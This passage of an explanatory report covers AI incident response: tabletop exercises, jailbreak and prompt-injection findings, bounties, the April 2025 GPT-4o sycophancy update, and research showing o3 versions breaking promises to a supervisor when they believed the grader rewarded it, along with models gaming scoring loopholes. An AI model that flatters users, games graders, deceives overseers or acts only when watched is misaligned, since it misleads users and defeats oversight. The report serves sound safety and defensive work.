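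The map includes the agent, its users, the models that monitor it, a human auditor and the blue team, which can shut the agent down. STPA applies the same four questions to every command. The table shows Mylius's answers for the shutdown command next to the answers the bank might give for its assistant.

| How the command could be unsafe | AI company | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The blue team leaves the agent running while data leaks | Nobody switches off the assistant |
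| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The blue team shuts down the agent though nothing has leaked | The bank acts on a false alarm, and customers can't get through by phone |
| It comes at the wrong time | The blue team delays the shutdown after an attempted leak | The bank waits until Monday |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The agent stays off long after the investigation ends | The bank restarts the assistant before the supplier has restored the model |

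The bank's analysts would then look for causes of the late shutdown. The alert might go to an inbox nobody reads at weekends, or the engineer might see it and assume it is a mistake. They would also check the feedback. In another of Mylius's cases, the company sends suspicious work to a human auditor, as it should, but the auditor wrongly approves it. A list of controls would show that the company had human review but would not reveal this failure.

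Evidence that STPA prevents incidents comes mainly from other kinds of system. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", presumably because the defects would have been repaired. That is a good result for the time involved, but the estimate was made with hindsight by people who could know which incidents had happened. Mylius demonstrates the method on one imagined deployment. To show that STPA finds more than a workshop does, researchers would have to have separate teams apply the two methods to the same system and compare their lists.

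A deployer can do this on a small scale. The bank's map would show the supplier changing the model, the bank's software filtering answers, the duty manager controlling the off switch and customers sending complaints. Drawing the map would reveal that the bank is not notified when the supplier changes the model. The bank could then use the unsafe commands as scenarios for later tabletop exercises and drills.

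### The US government's exercises

Some gaps are in how organisations work together, so no firm can find them alone. On 13 June 2024, CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents, at a Microsoft office in Virginia. More than 50 AI specialists from government agencies and companies, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, took part. They spent four hours working through a simulated cyberattack on an AI-enabled system and how they would share information about it.

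CISA official Clayton Romans said in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) that a simulated AI attack helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact at each other's organisations after an AI incident. Model testing would not have identified those contacts.

In a second exercise, CISA tested a draft playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were adopting AI. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, hosted the exercise. According to CISA, about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. CISA published the finished *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA may do with that information.

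More is public about the exercises' plans than about their results. CISA named many of the participants in the first exercise and published its goals. It did not disclose the scenario at the time, which Axios described as standard practice, but later put it online. In September 2025, CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* listed neither the second scenario nor an after-action report for either exercise. CISA sometimes publishes such reports, including *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), which covers a different exercise. Without one for the AI series, outsiders know that the agency tested a draft and later published a playbook, but not which faults the test exposed or whether the final version fixed them.

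CISA promised regular updates to the playbook. The announcement page now carries a notice that archived content may not reflect current policy. CISA may still maintain the playbook, but a firm should check the contacts and procedures in it before relying on them.

In *Thoughts*, Lucas, who appears to have attended the June exercise, praised it and asked for more. But Lucas considered "information sharing" too broad to solve as a single problem, since a cloud provider, a security vendor and the Department of Justice hold different data and have different reasons to withhold it. Companies may already have channels for sharing information but not use them because the risks seem to outweigh the benefits. A tabletop exercise tests this poorly because disclosing a fictional breach doesn't expose companies to lawsuits or lost customers.

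The gap had not closed by 2026. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for leading AI developers, wrote in May that the field was still in the early stages of building ways to share information, report incidents and respond to them, and warned against treating these as one task. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities. Some of the paper's researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, though independent reviewers checked the paper with that in mind.

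### Exercises at AI firms and deployers

AI firms disclose little about their own exercises. OpenAI confirmed in October 2026 that its teams discuss and work through a range of possible scenarios, while Anthropic declined to comment (Curi, 2026). *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, the article that carried these responses, reports that executives at several AI companies were privately preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. That may help the companies influence legislation after a disaster, but it wouldn't show whether engineers could stop the system that caused it.

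OpenAI has said more about its response plans. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit group that compares AI companies' safety practices, quotes OpenAI's description of thresholds for escalating an incident, response leads, on-call rotas and lessons added to the formal plans. The institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, though one may exist. OpenAI's description covers the right subjects, but it is the company's own account, and a rota shows only who should respond to an incident.

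Deployers can buy or borrow exercises. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-play about an invented AI system. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos just as governments need to know whether a particular video is real. Brennen says that few organisations are ready for AI failures. Google Cloud reports that its AI-assisted emergency drills with large financial firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland exposed blind spots and led to high-priority projects, though this is a vendor's account of its own service. Using AI to run a drill is also different from rehearsing an AI failure, so a bank that wants to rehearse an AI failure should ask for that specifically.

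### How well exercises work in other fields

Hospitals offer more evidence because they have long rehearsed for bombings, crashes and chemical spills. Ledbury and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on exercises for events with many casualties. Thirteen (59%) reported actions that the organisers had taken or planned, though some did not specify them. The figure therefore measures how often papers mentioned follow-up, not how often hospitals fixed problems or treated patients better. Hospitals may also have made fixes that the papers did not report.

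Nineteen of the 22 exercises were live and only two were tabletops, so the review offers little evidence on the value of discussion alone. Its warning about follow-up applies more widely. Ledbury and colleagues thought that many organisers treated the exercise as the end of the work, perhaps because preparing it took so much effort. An AI firm could easily do the same, since a well-attended tabletop looks good in a board report even if nobody changes the supplier's contract.

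Real emergencies would provide the best test of exercises. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed and interviewed healthcare staff who had responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Ledbury and colleagues report that staff credited a recent exercise for their confidence, but that it remained unclear whether staff who had attended it performed better than those who hadn't. People who attend exercises may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and nobody can observe how the same staff would have performed without the training.

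*Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, by Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, is more favourable. It concludes that staff could transfer what they learned in a cheap simulation, with whiteboards for hospital departments and symbols for patients, and that this made a significant difference in a real emergency. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the Manchester study. They reviewed 36 studies, of which 17 were qualitative and only five used patient data to assess performance in the exercise. They did not grade the studies' quality. Ledbury and colleagues' caution seems better supported.

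Ratwatte and colleagues also found that the cheap simulations and live exercises had similar benefits, such as exposing gaps in plans and helping staff understand their roles. A bank could take this as a reason not to spend heavily on realism, though the staff in those simulations still had to allocate beds and ambulances under time pressure, which is more demanding than describing what they would do. The closest equivalent for the bank would be to give its complaints team a hundred made-up conversations and an hour to find the false promises.

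Cybersecurity is closer to AI, but its evidence is weaker. Vykopal and colleagues screened 140 papers on tabletop exercises and reviewed the 14 that met their criteria. Three discussed assessing the participants. Six discussed evaluating the exercise, but none of those six reported using a specific research method. The review covered exercises with an educational aim, so it leaves out whatever companies have learned in private. A firm can't use it to predict how much faster its staff will respond after a tabletop exercise.

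Many organisers evaluate an exercise only by asking participants what they thought of it. An article in Domestic Preparedness notes that there is no industry standard for evaluating tabletops, and that a widely available US government form collects general opinions. The article, whose two writers work for a company that sells exercises, proposes a score that gives more weight to the exercise's objectives. But the score still adds up participants' ratings from 1 to 5, including their agreement that the organisation "has improved its ability to respond". Participants who enjoyed the exercise could raise that score without having learned how to switch the system off.

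### Confidence and performance after a review

After-action reviews have better evidence behind them than exercises do. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli published a meta-analysis of 46 studies of these reviews, or debriefs, in 2013. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* summarises the main finding: people who held debriefs were about 25% more effective on average than control groups. The result was similar for teams and individuals, and inside and outside medicine. The measures included people's ratings of themselves as well as performance in simulators and games, so the 25% partly reflects confidence.

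A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur covered 61 studies. The Australian Catholic University rates the meta-analysis as fairly low quality because it did not analyse why results differed between studies and its checks for missing unfavourable results produced mixed findings. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* reports no known systematic research on whether reviews of public health emergencies help.

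The 25% figure is hard to apply to an AI incident. A team that debriefs between simulator sessions can use what it learned almost at once. The bank's staff may not face a similar failure for a year, by which time some will have left and the supplier will have replaced the model. Many of the bank's repairs are also changes to contracts, software and permissions, which individual learning cannot replace. The meta-analysis is a good reason to hold the review and repeat the exercise soon afterwards, but not to expect a 25% better response.

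Participants' opinions of a debriefing method can differ from its effect on their performance. *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, a small randomised trial, compared teams that had a facilitator for their debriefs with teams that ran their own. The teams with a facilitator rated the debriefing as significantly more effective. However, teamwork scores rose by 1.2 points in the facilitated group and 1.4 in the other, and both groups improved by 0.5 points on following the standard order of emergency checks. The trial had no group without a debrief, so practice alone could explain the improvement. With so few participants, it could also have missed a real difference between the two groups.

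The other experiment, *Effects of using a cognitive aid on content and feasibility of debriefings*, tested a written guide for debriefing. Groups with the guide repeated themselves less and covered new topics, but the type of debriefing had no detectable effect on teamwork in the last simulated case. A facilitator or a checklist may help the bank make sure that its review covers the supplier and the customers. Neither result shows that staff would then stop a faulty assistant sooner.

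The bank can measure that itself. *Improving Mass Casualty Event Response* describes how independent evaluators from the health department assessed a full exercise at Yoseftal Hospital in Israel, and how a team then designed training around the weaknesses they found. The bank could have its internal auditors watch a Saturday drill before the repairs and another afterwards, with a different fault so that staff can't repeat their earlier answers. The auditors would record how long the staff took to recognise the incident and to stop the false promises, and what share of the affected customers they found. Two drills are too few to separate the effect of the repairs from luck or practice, but if the duty manager takes three hours to stop the promises in the first drill and ten minutes in the second, the bank at least knows that the switch works.

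## Feedback loops from findings and live use

The bank can use a timed drill to test whether its staff can stop a faulty assistant. The staff also have to notice the fault first, and afterwards repair it and make sure it doesn't come back.

### One failure from start to finish

Suppose the retailer's assistant is live, and the returns policy says that refunds go to the original method of payment. A customer who paid with a gift card and has since thrown it away asks how to get the refund. The policy doesn't cover this, so the assistant promises cash. It first does this on Monday at 10:00. The retailer detects the failure on Wednesday at 10:00, when a shop employee reports that a customer has come in to collect the cash.

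Staff then triage the report, deciding whether it is genuine, how serious it is and who should deal with it. The assistant's owner finds the conversation in the records and confirms that the assistant made the promise. This check matters because people sometimes report outputs that the system never produced. According to SecurityWeek, when a researcher claimed to have got around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only public information. It also searched recent use for signs that anyone else had succeeded. The retailer runs a similar search and finds 24 promises of cash. By noon the owner has contained the failure by setting the assistant to pass every question about gift-card refunds to staff.

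An engineer then reproduces the fault in 8 of 20 fresh conversations. After changing the details, the engineer finds that the assistant also invents an answer for customers with a cancelled credit card or a closed bank account. The fault is therefore wider than first reported, because the assistant can make up a refund method when the original one no longer exists.

To repair the fault, the head of returns writes a rule for all such cases, and the engineer instructs the assistant to pass any refund question that the policy doesn't answer to staff. The regression test contains the original question, several rewordings, the credit card and bank account versions, and some ordinary refund questions that the assistant must still answer. Without the ordinary questions, a repair that sent every customer to staff would pass. Software teams often seem to leave out regression tests. *PoCEvolve* (2026)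 found that 70.2% of public fixes for catalogued software flaws contained no test files, though some teams may keep their tests elsewhere.

The retailer releases the repair to 5% of conversations, then to all of them. Staff verify it by reading the first 100 live conversations about lost payment methods. If none contains an invented rule, the true failure rate in such conversations is probably below 3%. Staff also contact the customers who were expecting cash.

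### Four measures of the loop

| Measure | How to calculate it | Retailer's result | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first failure to the first report that staff recognise | 48 hours | The firm may not know when the first failure happened |
| Time to contain | From detection until customers stop receiving the failure | 2 hours | A firm that detects late can still look fast |
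| Share of findings closed | Findings with a verified repair, divided by all confirmed findings | 30 of 40, or 75% | Staff may repair the easy ones first, or reject hard ones as out of scope |
| Rate of recurrence | Closed findings that return within 90 days, divided by closed findings | 3 of 30, or 10% | A firm that stops retesting will find no recurrences |

The assistant made 24 false promises before anyone noticed and one more before the owner blocked the questions. The retailer would therefore gain much more from faster detection than from faster containment.

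Public reports tend to give the time from detection to containment, which is more flattering than the time a problem went unnoticed. In OpenAI's account of a July 2026 incident involving its models, the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity evaluation, stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. That figure excludes the time the activity had lasted before detection.

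Conventional software has better records of how long fixes take. *SoK* (2026) used a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software vendors and gives them 120 days to act. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Fixes for Google's Chrome browser were faster, with a median of 50 days for outside reports from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. These medians cover only flaws that were fixed. Whether a vendor fixes a flaw seems to depend on how the report reaches it, so a firm should publish the share of reported flaws it fixes as well as the time taken. An AI firm can often add a filter within hours, but retraining a model may take far longer than rewriting a few lines of code.

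The nearest public figures on recurrence come from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 jailbreaks already known to the programme worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before the testing finished, so 11 is a minimum. The trend is good, but it covers only attacks that the programme already had. Calculating a recurrence rate would also require knowing how many attacks Anthropic had tried to fix.

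### Microsoft's Phi-3 cycle

A developer can run the feedback loop before release, while it can still change the model itself. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft did this with Phi-3, a family of small language models, using a five-stage "break-fix" cycle.

The training team first takes public sets of safety examples, improves some of the answers using GPT-4, and writes new examples aimed at problems that an independent red team has reported. It then mixes this safety data with ordinary examples and trains the model on both, first to imitate good answers and then to favour the better of two answers. Next, the team runs benchmarks for safety and general quality and picks the versions worth sending to the red team, which attacks them. Finally, the team uses the weaknesses found by the benchmarks and attacks to decide what data the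 next round needs.

The red team imitated ordinary users who simply ask for harmful content and more determined users who try well-known tricks. In both roles, it made single requests and held longer conversations. PyRIT automated much of this, and testers checked its scores by hand.

Microsoft measured the result by testing versions of the models with and without the safety training on prompts that the red team had used. The trained versions produced 75% less harmful content, averaged across types of harm. Haider and colleagues warn that the percentages behind this figure are inflated because testers wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would see a harmful answer.

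The red team's findings shaped the training data, and the paper doesn't say that Microsoft kept the test prompts out of that data, so some of the 75% may come from repairing faults the team already knew about. The comparison is also with models that had no safety training, so it measures the combined effect of all the safety training. Haider and colleagues say that repeated rounds dealt with many more risks than a single round typically could. This is plausible, but they report no test of one round against several using the same amount of data.

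Other results in the paper are less favourable. On a public benchmark of 200 unsafe and 250 harmless prompts, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the unsafe prompts but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% and 12.4%, respectively. An 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 refused 81.5% of the unsafe prompts and only 2.4% of the harmless ones, so a model can be about as cautious as Phi-3-medium while refusing fewer harmless prompts. If harmful answers are the only failures tracked in a feedback loop, needless refusals will be recorded as successes.

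The cycle also left gaps. Microsoft's testers could still use role-play over several turns to get a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages they tested.

### Why repairing the reported wording fails

If the retailer had only told its assistant not to promise cash for lost gift cards, customers with cancelled credit cards would still have received invented answers. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) calculates how many tests such narrow repairs require. Suppose N attacks work, each test hits one at random, and each repair stops only the attack found. When k attacks remain, a test finds one of them with probability k/N, so the next new finding takes N/k tests on average. Finding and repairing all of them takes an average of N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) tests, or about 519 for 100 attacks.

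Now suppose the 100 attacks exploit five weaknesses, with 20 attacks for each, and every repair removes a whole weakness. The same sum with N = 5 gives about 11 tests. Even if only half the repairs work, the total is about 23. The saving is smaller if the tests rarely reach one of the weaknesses, since it may go unrepaired for a long time.

Experiments with software repairs are consistent with the model. In *P2Patch* (2026), AI agents repaired a flaw and confirmed that the original attack no longer worked. An attacking agent then looked for another way to exploit the same flaw and succeeded in two-fifths of runs. A firm that retested only the original attack would have accepted all 41 of those faulty repairs. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. These rounds were part of continuing contests,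 so they are not independent trials. In at least one, the attacker read the repair before getting around it. Real attackers can also read repairs when the code is public, but they usually can't read a chatbot's hidden instructions.

People defending language models did somewhat better. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write instructions for a model that guards their account and try to get past the models guarding other players' accounts. When victims returned to the game within a week of a break-in, they changed their defence in 78% of cases. Attacks worded very similarly to the one that had succeeded then became 24.5 percentage points less successful against that player, relative to other defenders. This is evidence about reworded attacks and provides little information about new methods. The data also end in February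 2024, when the models were much weaker.

Chen and colleagues also found that sharing attacks can spread them. Players could read every attack that had beaten them, and within a week they had used 10.0% of those attacks on somebody else, against 0.03% of comparable attacks they had not received. The game rewarded attacking, and most of the reuse came from players who were already attacking others, so a retailer's staff would presumably reuse fewer attacks. Still, a firm that circulates its findings can describe the method to everyone and give the full text only to the people who need it for the repair.

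### Tests to keep out of training

If an engineer adjusts the assistant until it passes 30 known questions, they learn little about how it will handle new ones. The retailer could give the engineer half of the questions and have somebody else keep the rest, run them after the repair and report only the pass rate. If the assistant passes 98% of the visible questions and 80% of the hidden ones, the repair is mostly tailored to the questions the engineer saw.

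Developers have a stronger reason to hold tests back, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, because they train on the examples directly.

Held-back tests also become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model that would each pass 90% of such questions in the long run. If it tests all 20 on 100 questions and keeps the best, that version will score about 95%, with the extra five points due to luck. Microsoft used its safety benchmarks to choose between versions of Phi-3, so its final scores on them may be slightly high for the same reason. The remedy is to save some tests for the end and to replace old ones. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web, OpenAI introduced harder multi-turn tests modelled on real conversations and planned to stop publishing results from an older set.

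Tests also need to cover how quickly a developer responds to findings. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that repairs newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. A red team with a prepared set of harmful requests could use a new jailbreak on all of them before the next repair, whereas a real attacker would spend most of the day on other work and might complete only a few. The developer therefore makes repairs after 24 hours or once the red team has completed as many requests as a real user could make in a day, whichever comes first.

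### What each channel catches after release

| Channel | What it catches well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | Replies that annoy people or plainly fail | Errors that please people, and conversations nobody rates |
| Usage monitoring | Known failures across many conversations, and repeated attempts at an attack | Failures nobody has defined, and harm after the conversation ends |
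| Staff reports | Odd behaviour, and false promises that reach a shop or call centre | Failures that customers never mention |
| Outside flaw reports | Problems the firm didn't think of, and flaws that several suppliers share | Problems whose finders don't know where to report them |
| Bug bounties | Difficult attacks that take skill and time | Anything the prize rules exclude |

In the gift-card case, ratings could have been misleading, because a customer who has just been promised cash may well give the assistant a thumbs up. Monitoring would not have detected the promises unless somebody had already set it to look for invented refund methods. The shop employee discovered the failure because the customer came to the shop.

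Monitoring is better at catching people who repeatedly try to break a system. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute spent months looking for jailbreaks that would work across many requests about biological weapons. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute believed that, towards the end, developing such a jailbreak triggered so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have been flagged and banned.

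Outsiders who find a flaw often don't know where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers were unaware of the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but most identified the model only by name or left further details to an open text box. To fix the flaw, a developer may also need to know the model's version and the product and country in which the person used it. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports.

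Recipients of flaw reports don't share them by default, so someone who finds a flaw in five companies' models has to fill in five forms. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several recipients. It should save reporters work, but how quickly the flaw gets fixed will still depend on the recipients.

Many firms also refuse the reports their users are most likely to make. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Of the policies that addressed each problem, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, 45% of harmful output, 27% of jailbreaks and 17% of hallucinations. Yet most of the 320 public incidents linked to these vendors concerned content safety. If the retailer told its supplier about the invented refund method, the supplier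 might well answer that hallucinations are out of scope, which is a good reason to agree a separate reporting route in the contract.

### Bounties and quick repairs

A bounty can attract more effort than most firms could organise themselves. When Anthropic invited people to break a prototype filter for dangerous scientific knowledge, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying over two months. Participants in the company's model safety bounty programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to its support pages, so other firms may learn little from their findings.

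A bounty's rules also limit which failures it can find. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March pays for ways to hijack an AI agent only if they work at least half the time. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, even though an attacker with 22 independent tries would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The threshold saves staff from chasing results they can't reproduce, but it is better suited to attacks on a single person than to attacks a criminal can send to thousands. The programme also excludes jailbreaks, for which OpenAI runs private campaigns.

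A firm that receives many reports has to decide which failures to fix first. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores how much the attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The four scores together give a level from 0 to 4, but if the attacker gains nothing, the level is 0 whatever the other scores. Reviewers may raise the level on other grounds but can't lower it. Because the first score depends on what other tools can do, a jailbreak may become less serious as those tools improve. The retailer would need a different scale, based on how many customers a failure reaches and what it costs them.

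Recent cases show that developers can act fast on a serious outside report. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent and found two security flaws. Its testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combination worked about half of the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. That summer, OpenAI also received more than a dozen detailed reports from the UK institute, met its staff roughly weekly, and changed its software, enforcement or classifiers in response. In June 2026 the security firm Zenity reported a way to plant a hidden agent that took instructions by email. SecurityWeek dates the report to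 4 June and the fix to 8 June.

These are among the best cases, since they involved expert reporters in direct contact with the developer or a striking demonstration. They are little evidence of how developers handle reports from ordinary users, and none came with a published test of whether related attacks still worked. The UK institute's work is the closest to such a test because the institute attacked again after each round of changes. It judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end, though it had help that real attackers lack, such as access to the monitoring model's reasoning.

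A repaired system does not stay secure either. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that by January 2026 testers had spent 1,700 hours red teaming one of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, although they did find narrower ones. In February the UK institute developed a new method of attack. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI keeps an automated attacker searching for weaknesses in its Atlas browser so that the company can repair them before criminals find them.

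### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

These feedback loops work only if their signals point to the right changes. In April 2025 OpenAI used a misleading signal to update GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what happened.

OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. For each update, it trained the model on good answers, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals to score its responses. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

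The new version then went through OpenAI's usual checks and generally did well on its prepared tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their responses with other users', and people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company decided to launch on the strength of the good results, despite the testers' unease.

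| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins the release |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is wrong, and late that night changes the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its full account |

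The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive acts and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them asked it for personal advice.

By the measures above, OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem and only hours to begin containing it. This part of the loop worked well, as the changed instructions provided a stopgap, like the retailer's block on gift-card questions, and the rollback removed the cause.

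OpenAI believes that its changes before release together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. If 70% of users who rate an honest answer give it a thumbs up, and 80% do so for a flattering one, a reward based on ratings trains the model to flatter. The A/B test can't reveal the mistake, because it also relies partly on ratings and will show that users are happier. OpenAI had two favourable results that partly measured the same thing, and the testers were the only independent check.

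OpenAI calls this an early assessment and did not publish a test with the rating signal removed, so it is unclear how much of the problem the ratings caused. Memory may have contributed in some cases.

The company promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as grounds to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, improve its prepared tests and A/B tests, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would let volunteers try some versions early and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had said in its first statement that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users soon tire of, but it would help less when a user remains happy with bad advice. The sycophancy tests seem more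 valuable because they don't depend on what users like.

The retailer could repeat the mistake without training a model. If it tries two sets of instructions for the assistant and keeps the set that customers rate higher, it may choose the one that leads the assistant to promise more refunds. It should check the promises against the policy before it looks at the ratings.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

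A better reward would have helped GPT-4o, but a model can also learn the wrong lesson from a correct reward. Suppose a developer finds in testing that its model breaks promises, and trains it on similar tests until it stops. The model may have learned to keep promises, but it would also pass the regression test if it had learned that graders reward promise-keeping and kept its promises only where it expected to be graded.

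*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model is following the automatic grader used in its training. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership the opposite, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. If each copy then favours what it was taught the grader prefers more than the other copy does, the model is following the grader.

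The first tests covered harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four stages of training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. This increase was clear in some tasks and weak or uncertain in others. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed much less during training, so it is unlikely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

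They then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that leadership wanted the opposite. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, and a second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. The late version's 9% rate of broken promises, which looks excellent, depended on a belief about the grader. Before it read any of the documents, it broke its promise about 87% of the time.

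The study covers one training run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks, and none of the versions was the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents many times before the method gave reliable results, but they did check it on models with a known aim. One of these, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests, followed the grader more than the original model did, with the average gap rising from 33 to 86 points. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* provides similar evidence, as models in four specially built games often learned to exploit loopholes in their scoring without being told to.

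This makes it hard for a developer to interpret a good score on any test that resembles the model's training. Højmark and colleagues argue that training against bad behaviour may only update a model's beliefs about what graders reward. Adding more varied tests to the training may not solve this, because a model that works out what each grader rewards will do well on all of them. *Physics of RL* even suggests, using a deliberately simple mathematical model, that more varied training makes this strategy more likely to win out.

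A developer should therefore keep some tests out of training permanently, including some that give the model no reason to expect a grader, such as replays of real conversations. If one of those tests exposes a problem, the developer can look for the cause in the rewards and training data before adding the failed examples to the next round, since training on them would make the test no longer useful as an independent check. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) also recommend checking versions of the model for this tendency throughout training, not only after release. They expect the tendency to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning and models become more aware of their situation.

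The retailer can't run such checks, and changing its assistant's instructions doesn't reward the model for anything. But the retailer can ask its supplier which of the supplier's quoted safety results come from tests that never influenced training.

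## Release decisions, stop authority and independent review

Suppose the bank's staff have finished testing a new version of their supplier's model. They have an estimated failure rate, a list of unrepaired faults and the results of a drill. Someone now has to decide whether to release the new version to customers. Someone must also be able to withdraw it if that decision proves wrong.

### A release decision from start to finish

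The bank makes the decision at a release gate, where a named person or body must approve a system before it goes further. Before testing starts, the bank writes down the results it will accept. For false refund promises, the 95% upper bound on the rate, rather than the observed rate, must not exceed 0.5% of conversations. With 6,000 conversations a day and refunds of $35, this limit allows up to 30 false promises a day, worth $1,050. The head of complaints considers 30 a day the most that staff could trace and correct.

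The testers run 1,000 conversations and find two false promises. The observed rate is 0.2%, but the upper bound is about 0.63%, so the new version fails. Without a limit set beforehand, a manager keen to launch could point to the 0.2% and call it low.

The bank has four options:

| Decision | When it makes sense | What the bank would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | Results are within every limit | Release to all customers |
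| Restrict | The failures cluster in one subject or group of users | Release, but send questions about fees to staff |
| Delay | More evidence or a repair could change the answer | Keep the old version and test again |
| Withdraw | A live version breaches a limit | Restore the old version or switch the assistant off |

The bank delays the release, and the testers agree to run another 1,000 conversations and count all 2,000, whatever they find. They find two more false promises, bringing the total to four, and the upper bound falls to 0.46%, within the 0.5% limit. They have to fix the number of conversations in advance, because testing until the bound dropped below the limit would give a bad version many chances to pass. Even one extra round makes a mistaken approval slightly more likely, so the bank allows only one.

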